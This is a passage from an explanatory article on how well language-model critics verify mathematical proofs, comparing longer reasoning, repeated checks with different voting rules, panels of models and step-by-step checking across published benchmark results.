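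Kong and colleagues sorted the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted at xhigh reasoning effort. Two-thirds contained faulty reasoning, such as a logical leap, a circular argument or a false claim. Another 22% had structural faults, such as an incomplete argument. Only 2 of the model's own 94 failed proofs had structural faults, so it evidently can overlook a kind of mistake that it rarely makes itself.

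Other models did worse, even at their highest effort settings. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 37.9% of the invalid proofs and gpt-oss-120B only 38.7%, though both accepted over 95% of the valid ones.

### Why a curve flattens

A flat curve can have several causes, and they call for different remedies. The simplest is that the critic is already close to the best possible score. For example, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten newer reasoning models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 600 answers to very hard exam questions to judge, along with the verified answers. The models were right 96.5% of the time on average, and changing the reasoning effort from medium to low affected neither their accuracy nor their leniency.

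That test was almost certain to give that result, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff took most of their labels from the judges themselves. If at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort gave the same verdict on an answer, they treated that verdict as correct. All 60 agreed on 429 of the 600 answers, so on those every judge was right by definition at both effort settings.

The gains also level off for models that solve problems. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500, two collections of fairly routine problems, was flat from 256 thinking tokens upwards. Accuracy did not plateau on the harder competition problems of AIME.

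GPT-5.5's score on advanced proofs stayed flat while it was still missing a quarter of the errors, so a lack of headroom can't explain the result. In the newest detailed sweep, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on records of computer use. Sol gained 6.7 points between no reasoning and high effort, using about 2,800 extra tokens per task. Going from high to max effort used another 7,100 tokens but added only half a point, bringing the score to 82.0. Human reviewers who labelled the same steps independently scored 95.4, about 13 points higher, so a lack of headroom doesn't explain this plateau either.

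Sometimes accuracy levels off because the critic stops thinking before it reaches the token cap, so raising the cap has no effect. Some models also set their own thinking length. Claude Opus 4.7, another of Grayzel's judges, did not accept a manual budget, so Grayzel could not vary its thinking by setting one. But unused budget explains a plateau only where the token count also levels off. Gemini's reasoning quadrupled and Sol's output more than doubled, so both models did think more, but their accuracy improved little.

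An average can also stay flat because changes cancel out. Between high and max effort, Sol's score for judging whether a step made progress rose from 69.8 to 74.7, but its feasibility score fell, cancelling most of that gain. Gemini's ten changed verdicts are a smaller example. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for AI agents across eight models and four benchmarks. Higher effort often raised the overall success rate, but agents also failed some tasks they had solved at lower effort. A critic can therefore get the same score at two settings and still judge a particular proof differently.

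Missing knowledge is another possible limit. A critic that doesn't know the conditions of a theorem can't tell that a proof has ignored them, however long it thinks. This probably accounts for some missed errors in doctoral mathematics, but in other cases the critic seems to have the knowledge but not use it. Naik and colleagues collected 140 flawed proofs and searched for prompts that would direct gpt-oss-120B to particular kinds of fault. In 137 of the proofs, at least one of twelve such prompts led the model to the real error. The search used those same proofs, which inflates the result, but the model must have had enough mathematics to recognise most of the errors once a prompt told it what kind of fault to look for.

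If a critic lacks direction, more tokens with the same general prompt may not provide it, and a critic with good directions may need few tokens. A small experiment on medical records is consistent with this. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a two-stage check for omissions in clinical notes, which outperformed a single general judgment. To test whether the gain came from extra reasoning, the researchers turned reasoning off. The check scored 0.828 without reasoning and 0.813 at medium effort, where guessing would score 0.5. The difference amounts to less than one of the 38 pairs of notes.

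Finally, the labels may be wrong or open to dispute, which limits any critic's measured accuracy. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites about 90.4% agreement between graders in mathematics competitions with pass-or-fail marking. If the graders of IMO-GradingBench were about as consistent, Gemini's 84.0% was closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

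*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 84 cases in which an automated judge called Jev was confident but, according to the labels, wrong. The combined verdict of three language models agreed with Jev in all 84 cases, at both medium and high reasoning effort. Either the models make the same mistakes even with more reasoning, or some of the labels are wrong, and it is hard to tell which from the scores alone.

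## The case for repeating the check and combining verdicts

A critic that misses an error on one run may catch it on the next, because language models pick their words partly at random. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) read through repeated judgements of the same proofs in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* and found that the critic often spotted the mistake in at least one judgement. So a user could run several short checks instead of one long chain of thought. But the checks will sometimes disagree, and combining their verdicts can discard the correct one.

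### Five checks and three rules

Suppose that each run of a critic catches the error in a flawed solution with probability 0.3 and raises a false alarm on a correct solution with probability 0.03. The critic runs five times, and the runs are independent. A majority vote rejects the flawed solution only if at least three runs report an error, which happens with probability

$$10(0.3)^3(0.7)^2 + 5(0.3)^4(0.7) + (0.3)^5 \approx 0.16.$$

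The any-flag rule misses the error only if all five runs miss it, so it catches the error with probability $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$. It also rejects a correct solution with probability $1 - 0.97^5 \approx 0.14$. The table also includes an intermediate rule, which rejects a solution when at least two runs flag an error.

| Rule | Errors caught | Correct solutions rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
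| One run | 30% | 3% | 0.46 |
| Majority of five | 16% | 0.03% | 0.28 |
| At least two of five | 47% | 0.8% | 0.64 |
| Any of five | 83% | 14% | 0.85 |

The majority vote uses five times as much compute as a single run and catches about half as many errors. Voting returns the critic's usual verdict more often than a single run does, and here the usual verdict on a flawed solution is "no error". If each run caught 60% of errors, a majority of five would catch 68%. Voting is therefore worthwhile only when the critic catches an error more than half the time.

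### When the runs share their mistakes

Runs of one model are not independent, because they share its blind spots. Suppose the critic always misses half of the errors and catches each of the others with probability 0.6. The average catch rate is still 0.3, but the any-flag rule now catches 49% of errors instead of 83%, and extra runs cannot raise that above 50%. The majority vote improves from 16% to 34%, because the critic now catches half of the errors more often than not.

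Correlation between runs also changes the false alarm rate. If all false alarms fall on the same tenth of correct solutions, each flagged with probability 0.3 per run, the any-flag rule rejects 8% of correct solutions instead of 14%, and the majority vote rejects 1.6% instead of almost none. If the five runs always agreed, both rules would match a single run, catching 30% of errors and rejecting 3% of correct solutions.

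*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for how much correlation weakens a vote. If each of $N$ voters is right with probability $p$, and the average correlation between two voters is $\rho$, then the share of correct votes has variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr).$$

When the errors of $N$ voters have an average correlation of $\rho$, their averaged verdict has the same variance as that of $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$ independent voters. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten different AI judges, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, any number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

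### Majority votes that changed little

Pandit and colleagues tested majority voting on the step-level task of Hard2Verify. They had gpt-oss-20B judge every solution 32 times at low effort. To simulate smaller panels, they drew between 4 and 16 of the 32 responses at random, ten times for each panel size, and took the majority verdict on each step. No panel size scored meaningfully better than a single response.

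The voting rule may also explain this result, which Pandit and colleagues take as support for longer thinking. At low effort, gpt-oss-20B scored 59.69, which implies that it caught about 43% to 45% of the wrong steps if it accepted at least 90% of the correct ones. (At high effort it accepted about 93%.) Majority voting helps little when a critic catches slightly under half of the errors, because it makes detection more reliable only for errors the critic usually catches, and it drops any error that only a minority of responses flag. The experiment is good evidence against majority voting with this critic. But Pandit and colleagues did not apply the any-flag rule to the same 32 responses, so they did not show that repeated checks are useless in general.

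*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rules on 300 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, using "pessimistic verification" as its name for the any-flag rule. A proof counted as correct only if the human grader had given it full marks. As the number of runs grew, balanced F1 rose steadily under the any-flag rule and barely moved under the majority vote. Twelve runs under the any-flag rule raised balanced F1 from 0.78 to 0.87 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.52 to 0.77 for the much weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B.

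Huang and colleagues argue that a single run often has a low probability of catching an error, and repetition raises that probability, while baseless objections are rare because a model usually has to explain what is wrong. But the method also depends on false alarms falling repeatedly on the same proofs. In a single run, GPT-5-mini rejected 7.7% of the correct proofs. If twelve runs had been independent, the any-flag rule would have rejected about 62% of them, and balanced F1 could not have exceeded 0.55. It reached 0.87, which requires accepting at least 77% of the correct proofs.

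Some of those proofs probably deserved rejection. Huang and colleagues read 20 cases in which GPT-5-mini had rejected a proof that the benchmark labels correct. In 10 cases it had found a critical error that the human graders had overlooked, in 6 it had found a minor flaw, and in 4 its objection was nonsense. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. These cases come from a version of the method that also splits the proof into parts. The any-flag rule raised both models' scores, but a user of the weaker model would get many baseless rejections.

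Majority voting can also fail with a strong critic. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs that gpt-oss-120B, a weaker model, had written for two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 contained critical errors, yet GPT-5 accepted 7. Taking the majority of five judgements did not fix this, and neither did giving GPT-5 a correct solution for comparison. GPT-5 presumably accepted those proofs on most runs, in which case the majority verdict would also be wrong.

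### Sixty-four checks, and a check on the objections

The any-flag rule becomes very strict with many runs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model both to write proofs and to check them. For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 candidate proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then rewrote the best candidates in response to the objections, for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts judged that it fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 in the 2024 Putnam competition. The proofs of the fully solved problems had all passed every check.

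The critic from the worked example has a false alarm rate of 3%, so only 14% of correct proofs would pass every one of 64 independent checks. A system that writes its own proofs can tolerate these false rejections, because it can use other candidates or rewrite a rejected proof to make it clearer. Someone who has to grade a single proof by another author has neither option.

When Shao and colleagues labelled proofs for training, they also checked the objections. The model analysed each proof several times. If an analysis reported a problem, the model judged several times whether the problem was real, and a majority had to confirm it. A proof received a low score only if enough of the harshest analyses were confirmed. It received full marks if no analysis found a genuine problem. Shao and colleagues discarded unclear cases or sent them to human experts. In the last two rounds of training,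 this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. They report that its labels agreed well with expert judgements, but don't give a rate.

The procedure starts an investigation after a single objection because finding an error may take many attempts. Confirming an error that someone has already pointed out is easier, so a majority is more likely to be right. Suppose that in the five-run example a second critic confirms 90% of the real errors and 20% of the false alarms. Each run then has a 0.27 probability of a confirmed catch on a flawed solution and a 0.006 probability of a confirmed false alarm on a correct one. Over five runs, the any-flag rule catches 79% of errors and rejects only 3% of correct solutions.

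Mahdavi and colleagues tried a related method, in which the critic judged the same proof several times and then chose the best judgement through a series of comparisons. On 204 competition proofs, most of them flawed, this raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 46% to 54% for gpt-oss-120B and from 22% to 31% for a version of Qwen3-30B, compared with a majority vote of five judgements. But the critics also wrongly rejected more of the correct proofs, up from about 1% to 9% for gpt-oss-120B and from almost none to 6% for Qwen3.

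### Using the count instead of the verdict

Repeated checks can help choose the best of several solutions even when a majority vote does not. Suppose 10 of 32 runs object to one proof and 1 of 32 objects to another. A majority vote accepts both, but the second is the safer choice because it drew fewer objections. When Mahdavi and colleagues had models pick the best of eight proofs by average score, accuracy improved with the number of judgements and levelled off at around 32 per proof.

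Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, found a similar benefit in competitive programming. Their model wrote eight programs for each problem, and the system submitted the one with the most favourable verdicts. The submitted program was correct on about 43% of problems with one verdict per program and about 48% with eight. A perfect critic would have reached about 54%, since all eight programs were wrong on the other problems. Eight verdicts therefore closed a little under half of the gap, and the researchers attribute the rest mainly to the critic's limited ability to tell right programs from wrong ones.

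### Twelve calls with eight prompts

If runs of one prompt share blind spots, different prompts might direct the critic to different kinds of error. Naik and colleagues started from their twelve fault-finding prompts for gpt-oss-120B. They did not simply apply the any-flag rule, because some prompts were far too strict. One rejected 37% of correct proofs by itself.

Instead, they had an AI coding agent search for a combination of prompts and a voting threshold that would give the best balanced accuracy. The resulting ensemble calls the critic twelve times, five times with a general grading prompt and once with each of seven specialised prompts. Some of these ask the critic to check the proof step by step, to compare what the proof shows with what the problem asks, or to check that every theorem's conditions hold. The ensemble accepts a proof if at least 8 of the 12 calls judge it correct,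 so five objections are enough to reject it. This is stricter than a majority vote, which would need seven objections, and much more lenient than the any-flag rule.

Compared with the best single prompt for each model, the ensemble raised balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points and agreement among verdicts from repeated runs by up to 15.9 points. On IMO-GradingBench, gpt-oss-120B with the ensemble missed 14% of the flawed proofs and rejected 14% of the correct ones. This result may somewhat overstate the ensemble's accuracy, because the search had used 200 proofs from the same benchmark. However, the search used only gpt-oss-120B, and the other three open models also improved.

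Naik and colleagues then tested whether the variety of prompts mattered or only the number of calls. They ran the best single prompt twelve times and chose the voting threshold after seeing the results, which should have favoured repetition. The varied ensemble still had higher balanced accuracy and more repeatable verdicts for both models, Qwen3.5-35B and gpt-oss-120B. Merging all the prompts into one long prompt and running it once did no better than an ordinary prompt, so the critic apparently needs a separate run for each kind of check.

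Naik and colleagues attribute the difference to votes being less correlated when the prompts target different faults. This is plausible, but the search selected prompts for accuracy as well as variety, so some of the advantage may come from better wording.

In a comparison on 400 proofs, the ensemble without high reasoning effort beat a single prompt with high effort on both accuracy and repeatability for three of the four open models. For gpt-oss-120B, the single high-effort prompt was more accurate. Running the ensemble at high effort improved results further, so the gains from ensembling and longer thinking can add up.

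### Three different models

Another way to vary the checks is to use different models. Grayzel had gpt-oss-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B grade all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench. One rule passed a proof if at least two models passed it. The other required all three to pass it, which is the same as the any-flag rule. Compared with the majority rule, requiring unanimity raised precision (the share of passed proofs that human graders had also passed) from 0.744 to 0.855, but lowered recall (the share of human-passed proofs that the rule also passed) from 0.912 to 0.777. The table converts these figures into missed errors and false alarms.

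| Judge or rule | Missed errors | False alarms | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 18% | 11% | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10% | 19% | 0.86 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 28% | 5% | 0.82 |
| Majority of three | 16% | 9% | 0.87 |
| Any of three objects | 7% | 22% | 0.85 |

Here the majority vote does slightly better than any single model on balanced F1. This is consistent with the arithmetic of voting, because each of the three models catches well over half of the flawed proofs. On plain agreement with the human graders, the any-flag rule was ahead, 87.9% to 86.3%, but the difference could be chance, and the rule benefits from about two-thirds of the proofs being flawed.

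The three models come from different companies, but they make many of the same mistakes. All three accepted the same 45 of the 659 flawed proofs, when only about 3 would be expected if their misses were independent. Human graders had given 32 of those 45 a borderline score of 4 or 5 out of 7. The judges could answer only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so a judge that considered such a proof mostly right had to choose between a clear fail and a pass.

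Running one model three times brought much of the same benefit. On a sample of about 200 proofs, single runs of gpt-oss-120B agreed with the humans 85.1% of the time on average. Agreement was 84.7% when a majority of three runs decided the verdict and 88.8% when all three had to pass the proof. Gemma also gained more from unanimity than from a majority, but DeepSeek, the strictest of the three models, did not. Requiring all three different models to pass a proof averaged 90.2%, so using different models added only a little beyond running gpt-oss-120B three times and requiring unanimity.

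Mahdavi and colleagues were less successful with mixed panels. When they averaged different judges' scores to choose the best proof, the panel generally did no better than its strongest member. The exception was a panel that included a small model trained on proofs from the same collection as the test.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that panels of different models do better than repeated samples from one model at choosing final answers to mathematics problems. Repeated samples tend to give the same wrong answer, while different models tend to give different wrong answers, so the correct one can win even without an absolute majority. This advantage doesn't carry over to a critic's verdict on a whole solution, because there are only two possible verdicts and every judge that misses the error votes for the same wrong one.

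Mixed panels may also become less useful as judges improve. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were more strongly correlated among the accurate frontier models they tested, including models from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which tested judges on whether one sentence follows from another, estimates that a panel of nine is worth about two independent votes. Neither result comes from checking proofs, but Grayzel's 45 shared mistakes also suggest that judges' errors are correlated.

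The best rule can change from one collection of proofs to another. Before grading the last 600 proofs in IMO-GradingBench, Grayzel predicted that unanimity would win, but it tied with the majority at 87.3%. On ProofBench, a separate collection of 435 proofs, the majority did better. One judge, DeepSeek, rejected 39% of the correct proofs there, and a rule that lets any one judge reject a proof will reject all of those too. Unanimity rejected 41% of the correct proofs, compared with 18% for the majority. Hossain and colleagues also found that the best voting method depends on whether most of the judges share an error or only a small group does. They recommend choosing the method on examples with trusted labels before using it on new ones.

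## The case for checking each step or passage separately

A critic that checks a long proof in a single call may use most of its reasoning on a few steps and barely examine the rest. If it barely examines the same steps every time, repeating the check won't help. Some researchers therefore divide the solution and check each part in a separate call, with its own chain of thought.

### One call for each step

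To check step $k$, the critic gets only the problem and the solution up to and including step $k$. It reasons and then returns 1 if step $k$ is correct or 0 if it isn't. The software calls the critic once for each step and reports the earliest step with a 0 as the first error. If every step gets a 1, the solution passes. Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this procedure in *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Process Evaluators*. They told the critic not to solve the problem and to judge only whether the step was logically correct, not whether it was useful.

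In the problem about multiples of 4 or 6, the call for step 2 contains the problem and steps 0 to 2. The critic only has to decide whether the numbers divisible by both 4 and 6 are the multiples of 24. Once the critic gives step 2 a 0, the verdict on step 3 no longer matters, so software that checks the steps in order could stop there.

Stepwise checking rejects a solution if the critic flags any step, so false alarms add up and the critic must rarely flag a correct step. Suppose the critic wrongly flags each correct step with probability $f$, independently, and catches the first wrong step with probability $c$. It accepts a correct solution of $N$ steps with probability $(1-f)^N$. If the first error is at step $j$, counting from 0, it correctly locates the error with probability $c(1-f)^j$. The critic accepts 85% of correct eight-step solutions when $f = 0.02$, but only 66% when $f = 0.05$.

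### Results on ProcessBench

Kim and colleagues compared stepwise checking with a single pass over the whole solution and with a majority vote over eight such passes. ProcessBench solutions have 7.56 steps on average, so stepwise checking and the vote need about the same number of calls. They also combined the two methods by checking each step several times and taking a majority vote on each. With eight runs per step, this takes about 60 calls per solution.

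The table shows balanced F1, averaged over the four parts of ProcessBench. The first two critics are ordinary language models, and the other three had training in long reasoning. The vote scores for the first two come from Zheng and colleagues.

| Critic | One pass | Vote over eight | Stepwise | Stepwise with votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.8 | 5.1 | 22.1 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.0 | 49.3 | 60.0 | – |
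| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |

Stepwise checking beat the vote for every critic, but the margin varied a lot. It was only 0.8 points for the strongest critic, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which could be due to chance, and just under 4 points for the other two reasoning models.

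The best evidence for the method is Qwen2.5-32B's margin of almost 11 points. When it judged whole OlympiadBench solutions by a majority vote over eight judgments, it accepted 95.9% of the correct ones but located only 25.3% of the errors. Voting helps little when a critic usually misses the error. With stepwise checking it scored 54.2 on the same solutions, which requires locating at least 37% of the errors. Checking one step at a time evidently helped it notice mistakes it would otherwise have missed.

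The benefit also depended on how hard the problems were. Compared with a single pass, stepwise checking raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score by 7.3 points on Omni-MATH but lowered it by 3.6 on the grade-school problems in GSM8K. The model already scored 83.9 on GSM8K with one pass, so it had less to gain, and every extra call added another chance of a false alarm.

The match in computation is only approximate, because Kim and colleagues matched the number of calls rather than the number of tokens, and a call about one step might need less reasoning than a call about a whole solution. The number of calls also varied with solution length. GSM8K solutions average about 5 steps and OlympiadBench solutions about 9, so stepwise checking made fewer calls than the vote on the easy GSM8K problems and slightly more on the hard OlympiadBench problems.

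A better critic can also make the extra calls unnecessary. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 with a single run, higher than any of these models did with about 60 calls.

### More computation without longer thinking

Kim and colleagues conclude that a critic's performance "improves monotonically" (always rises) as it generates more reasoning tokens. The averages for four of the five critics in the table fit this. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 14.8 with one pass and 5.1 with the vote, although those scores come from different research teams. The averages also cover only three levels of computation (one call, about eight, and about 60), and the procedure changes from one level to the next. None of the comparisons involves lengthening a single chain of thought. The result supports using more computation for checking, but it can't show whether a critic should think for longer in one go.

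The claim also fails on parts of the benchmark. On GSM8K, QwQ-32B-Preview scored 88.0 with a vote over eight passes and 86.8 with the combined method, which used several times as many calls. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 83.9 with one pass, 80.3 with stepwise checking, and 86.6 with the combined method.

A second experiment gives less support to stepwise checking. Kim and colleagues had critics choose the best of eight solutions to problems in mathematics, science and programming. Without a critic, a single solution was correct 38.2% of the time. The table shows accuracy with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B as the critic.

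| How the critic scored each solution | Calls per solution | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One call, labelling every step | 1 | 48.1% |
| One call, judging the whole solution | 1 | 51.1% |
| A separate call for each step | about 10 | 50.3% |
| Average of whole-solution and stepwise scores | about 11 | 52.0% |

Checking each step in a separate call worked better than labelling all the steps in one call. However, it did slightly worse than giving a single verdict on the whole solution, and it took about ten times as many calls. Part of the reason it did worse is that Kim and colleagues counted a mathematics solution as correct if its final answer was right. A stepwise critic was therefore marked wrong when it rejected a right answer for bad reasoning, although some of those rejections were justified.

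The average of the two scores did best because the whole-solution critic often gave several candidates nearly identical scores, and the stepwise scores broke the tie. Kim and colleagues got almost the same accuracy by checking steps only in solutions that the whole-solution critic had rated almost certainly correct. This uses less compute because it skips the stepwise check for solutions with obvious errors.

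### How much of QwQ's gain came from recovered verdicts

QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, gained 24 points from stepwise checking, far more than the other critics. It also gained 21 points from the majority vote, which usually adds little, possibly because many of its single runs produced no usable verdict. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports a substantial number of such outputs from QwQ and similar models used as critics on ProcessBench.

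A run without a verdict counts as a mistake. If a vote ignores those runs, it can raise the score even when the remaining verdicts are no better than before. Suppose a share $u$ of runs fail and a single pass has accuracy $a$. A vote that did nothing except replace the failed runs with usable ones would raise accuracy to about

$$\frac{a}{1-u}.$$

Zheng and colleagues published QwQ's accuracy separately for correct and flawed solutions, both for one pass and for the vote. Kim and colleagues give identical vote scores, which they probably reused from Zheng and colleagues. The last column shows the share of failed runs that would explain the whole improvement.

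| Part of ProcessBench | Solutions | One pass | Vote over eight | Failed runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | correct | 67.4% | 95.3% | 29% |
| GSM8K | flawed | 74.9% | 81.6% | 8% |
| MATH | correct | 54.2% | 79.3% | 32% |
| MATH | flawed | 58.6% | 78.1% | 25% |
| OlympiadBench | correct | 31.9% | 54.6% | 42% |
| OlympiadBench | flawed | 37.8% | 61.4% | 38% |
| Omni-MATH | correct | 41.9% | 68.0% | 38% |
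| Omni-MATH | flawed | 29.5% | 55.7% | 47% |

Accuracy rose on both correct and flawed solutions. A critic that had only become stricter would have caught more errors but accepted fewer correct solutions, so a change in strictness can't explain the result. Recovered verdicts can explain it, and the required failure rates are plausible for a model that tends to loop on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues also had the model always pick its most likely next token in the single pass, which can make loops more common.

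The GSM8K figures don't fit as well, since 8% and 29% are far apart. Recovered verdicts could explain most of the 21-point improvement, and ordinary voting gains probably account for some of it too. Neither research team reports how many runs failed, so this split is a guess.

Stepwise checking could recover verdicts in the same way, because the model has less to keep track of when it is asked about one step. Its 3.8-point lead over the vote is therefore the fairer measure of what it adds for QwQ.

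### Splitting a proof into passages

A long proof may have dozens of lines, and checking each one in a separate call would be wasteful if the proof contains an obvious error. Huang and colleagues tested two ways of splitting proofs into larger passages, both of which use the any-flag rule.

Their "vertical" method cuts the proof into passages of at most a fixed number of lines and calls the critic once for each. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they give the critic the complete proof as context but ask it to look for errors only in that passage. Shorter passages generally gave better results, but the benefit varied between collections of proofs. The method also applies the same effort to every proof, including those a quick read would have rejected.

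The "progressive" method starts with that quick read of the whole proof. If the critic finds no error, the software cuts the proof in half and the critic checks each half. If both halves pass, it checks the quarters, and so on. With $n$ rounds, a proof gets at most $2^n - 1$ checks. Huang and colleagues mostly used three rounds and a minimum passage length of six lines. A 24-line proof that passes every round then gets one check of the whole, two of 12 lines and four of 6 lines.

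The table shows GPT-5-mini's results on the 300 proofs from IMO-GradingBench. The first row's error rate is calculated from the other two published figures.

| Method | Flawed proofs rejected | Correct proofs accepted | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check of the whole proof | 68% | 92.3% | 0.780 |
| Progressive, up to seven checks | 84.2% | 85.7% | 0.849 |

The method halved the missed errors and nearly doubled the false alarms, although many of the model's objections to supposedly correct proofs were justified. On all 1,000 proofs in the collection, balanced F1 rose by a similar amount, from 0.768 to 0.833.

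These gains come from two changes at once, since the critic makes more checks and also looks at smaller passages. The closest comparison is with Huang and colleagues' method of checking the whole proof twelve times. GPT-5-mini did slightly better with that method, at 0.87, while the weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B did slightly better with the progressive method, at 0.79 against 0.77. Splitting the proof therefore made little difference to the best accuracy.

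The progressive method used far fewer tokens than the twelve whole-proof checks, about a fifth as many for GPT-5-mini. Huang and colleagues suggest that reading passages closely is more efficient than repeated superficial reading. But the progressive method stops as soon as it finds an error, while all twelve whole-proof checks ran to the end. Running those checks one at a time and stopping at the first objection would also have saved tokens on flawed proofs, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the saving comes from splitting the proof and how much from stopping early.

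Huang and colleagues also used the method to improve proofs. Gemini 3 Pro wrote solutions to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and revised them in response to a critic's objections. Without a critic, it scored 13 out of 42 points. It scored 17 with twelve whole-proof checks and 22 with a four-round progressive check, which also used about a quarter fewer tokens. But four of the progressive check's five extra points came from one problem, so the two methods might rank differently in another run.

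### Asking for a label on every step

A critic might also look more closely at each step if the prompt requires a verdict on every one, even within a single call. Pandit and colleagues tested this on Hard2Verify by giving 23 models two prompts, one asking for the first wrong step and one asking for a yes or no on every step.

The every-step prompt raised balanced F1 for 12 models and lowered it for 11. The largest gain was 12.5 points, for gpt-oss-20B, and the largest loss was 11.6, for Seed-OSS-36B. Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling every step forces closer inspection, which helps strong models and can hurt weaker ones.

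Their published figures can be used to check that explanation. Each cell in the table gives the result for the first-error prompt, then the result for the every-step prompt. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Critic | Correct solutions accepted (of 42) | First errors located (of 158) | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33 → 36 | 99 → 107 | 69.7 → 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 → 34 | 83 → 81 | 52.5 → 62.8 |
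| gpt-oss-20B | 22 → 38 | 63 → 67 | 45.3 → 57.8 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 37 → 41 | 48 → 32 | 45.2 → 33.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39 → 41 | 19 → 10 | 21.3 → 11.9 |

The two largest gains came almost entirely from fewer false alarms. Gemini accepted 12 more correct solutions but located two fewer errors. With the every-step prompt, 19 of the 23 models accepted more correct solutions. A request for "the first incorrect step" may bias a critic toward reporting one, even though the prompt allows it to answer that there is none.

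GPT-5 located eight more errors, as closer inspection would predict. Seed-OSS-36B and GPT-4.1 already accepted most correct solutions, so the change mainly made them miss more errors. The every-step prompt made most critics more lenient, which helped those that had objected too often and hurt those that had missed too many errors.

The experiment included only 42 correct solutions, so each one changes accuracy on that half of the score by 2.4 percentage points, and the exact gains are uncertain. Pandit and colleagues sensibly advise users to test both prompts on their own critic. The experiment provides little evidence about separate calls, which worked better than a list of labels in the test that involved choosing among eight solutions.

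### What a critic misses when it sees only a part

Mathematicians often state a claim first and prove it afterwards. Suppose someone claims in step 3 of a proof that $n$ must be even, then shows in step 4 that an odd $n$ leads to a contradiction. A critic that sees only steps 0 to 3 may reject the claim because it has no justification yet. The critic may also reject a step for an error that is corrected later, as Kim and colleagues found in some of the steps their critic flagged.

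Huang and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the critic the whole proof. They also instruct it to excuse small slips that the proof later corrects, but they still have it check whether the passage relies on anything that the problem or earlier steps have not justified. A critic that applies this check literally could reject the claim about $n$ even when it can see the proof of that claim.

A critic that checks each step separately can miss omissions. A proof might handle positive numbers correctly, then negative numbers correctly, and never mention zero. Neither case contains a wrong step, so the critic has nothing to flag. Pandit and colleagues' human annotators faced the same difficulty. When a proof left out a case, no particular step was to blame, so the annotators had to mark the conclusion as wrong.

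A stepwise critic can still catch the omission at the last step, where it has the entire solution, if it checks whether the conclusion follows from everything before it. The progressive method has a better safeguard because it checks the whole proof first. If that check misses the gap, the later rounds cover smaller and smaller passages and are less suited to finding it.

The results also depend on where the text is divided. A break in the middle of an equation or argument can make a sound passage look wrong. ProcessBench avoids much of this problem because Zheng and colleagues had a language model divide the solutions into logically complete steps. They did this because some of the original solutions had many tiny fragments and others had long paragraphs that combined several ideas. Anyone checking ordinary model output has to divide it into steps first.

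Kim and colleagues measured how better step divisions affect trained process reward models, which also score solutions step by step. When they used a language model to divide the solutions instead of relying on formatting such as line breaks, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's accuracy at choosing among eight solutions rose from 48.2% to 49.9%. This 1.7-point gain is more than twice the margin by which stepwise checking beat the vote for their strongest critic on ProcessBench.

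## Forced continuation and critics that fail to finish

A critic's score can fall when it reasons at length because it reaches the right verdict and then changes it. The score can also fall because the critic runs out of tokens before giving any verdict, which tests usually count as a mistake. Stopping sooner would avoid the first problem, but for the second, the user may only need a way to elicit a verdict.

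### How forced continuation works

In forced continuation, the software removes the marker that ends a model's thinking and adds a phrase such as "Wait". *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes two versions. In one, the researcher sets how many times to add "Wait". In the other, the researcher sets an exact number of tokens, and the software keeps adding "Wait" until the chain of thought reaches that number.

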